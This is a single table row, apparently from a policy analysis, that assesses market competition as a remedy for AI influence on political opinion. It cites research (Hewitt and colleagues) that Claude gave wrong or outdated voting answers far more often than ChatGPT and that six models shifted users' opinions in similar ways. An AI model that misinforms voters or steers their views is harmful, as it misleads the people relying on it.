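| Competition | Helps if users can compare error rates | Weak where rival models lean the same way | About a third of Claude's voting answers were wrong or outdated, against a tenth of ChatGPT's; six models moved opinion in similar ways (Hewitt and colleagues) |
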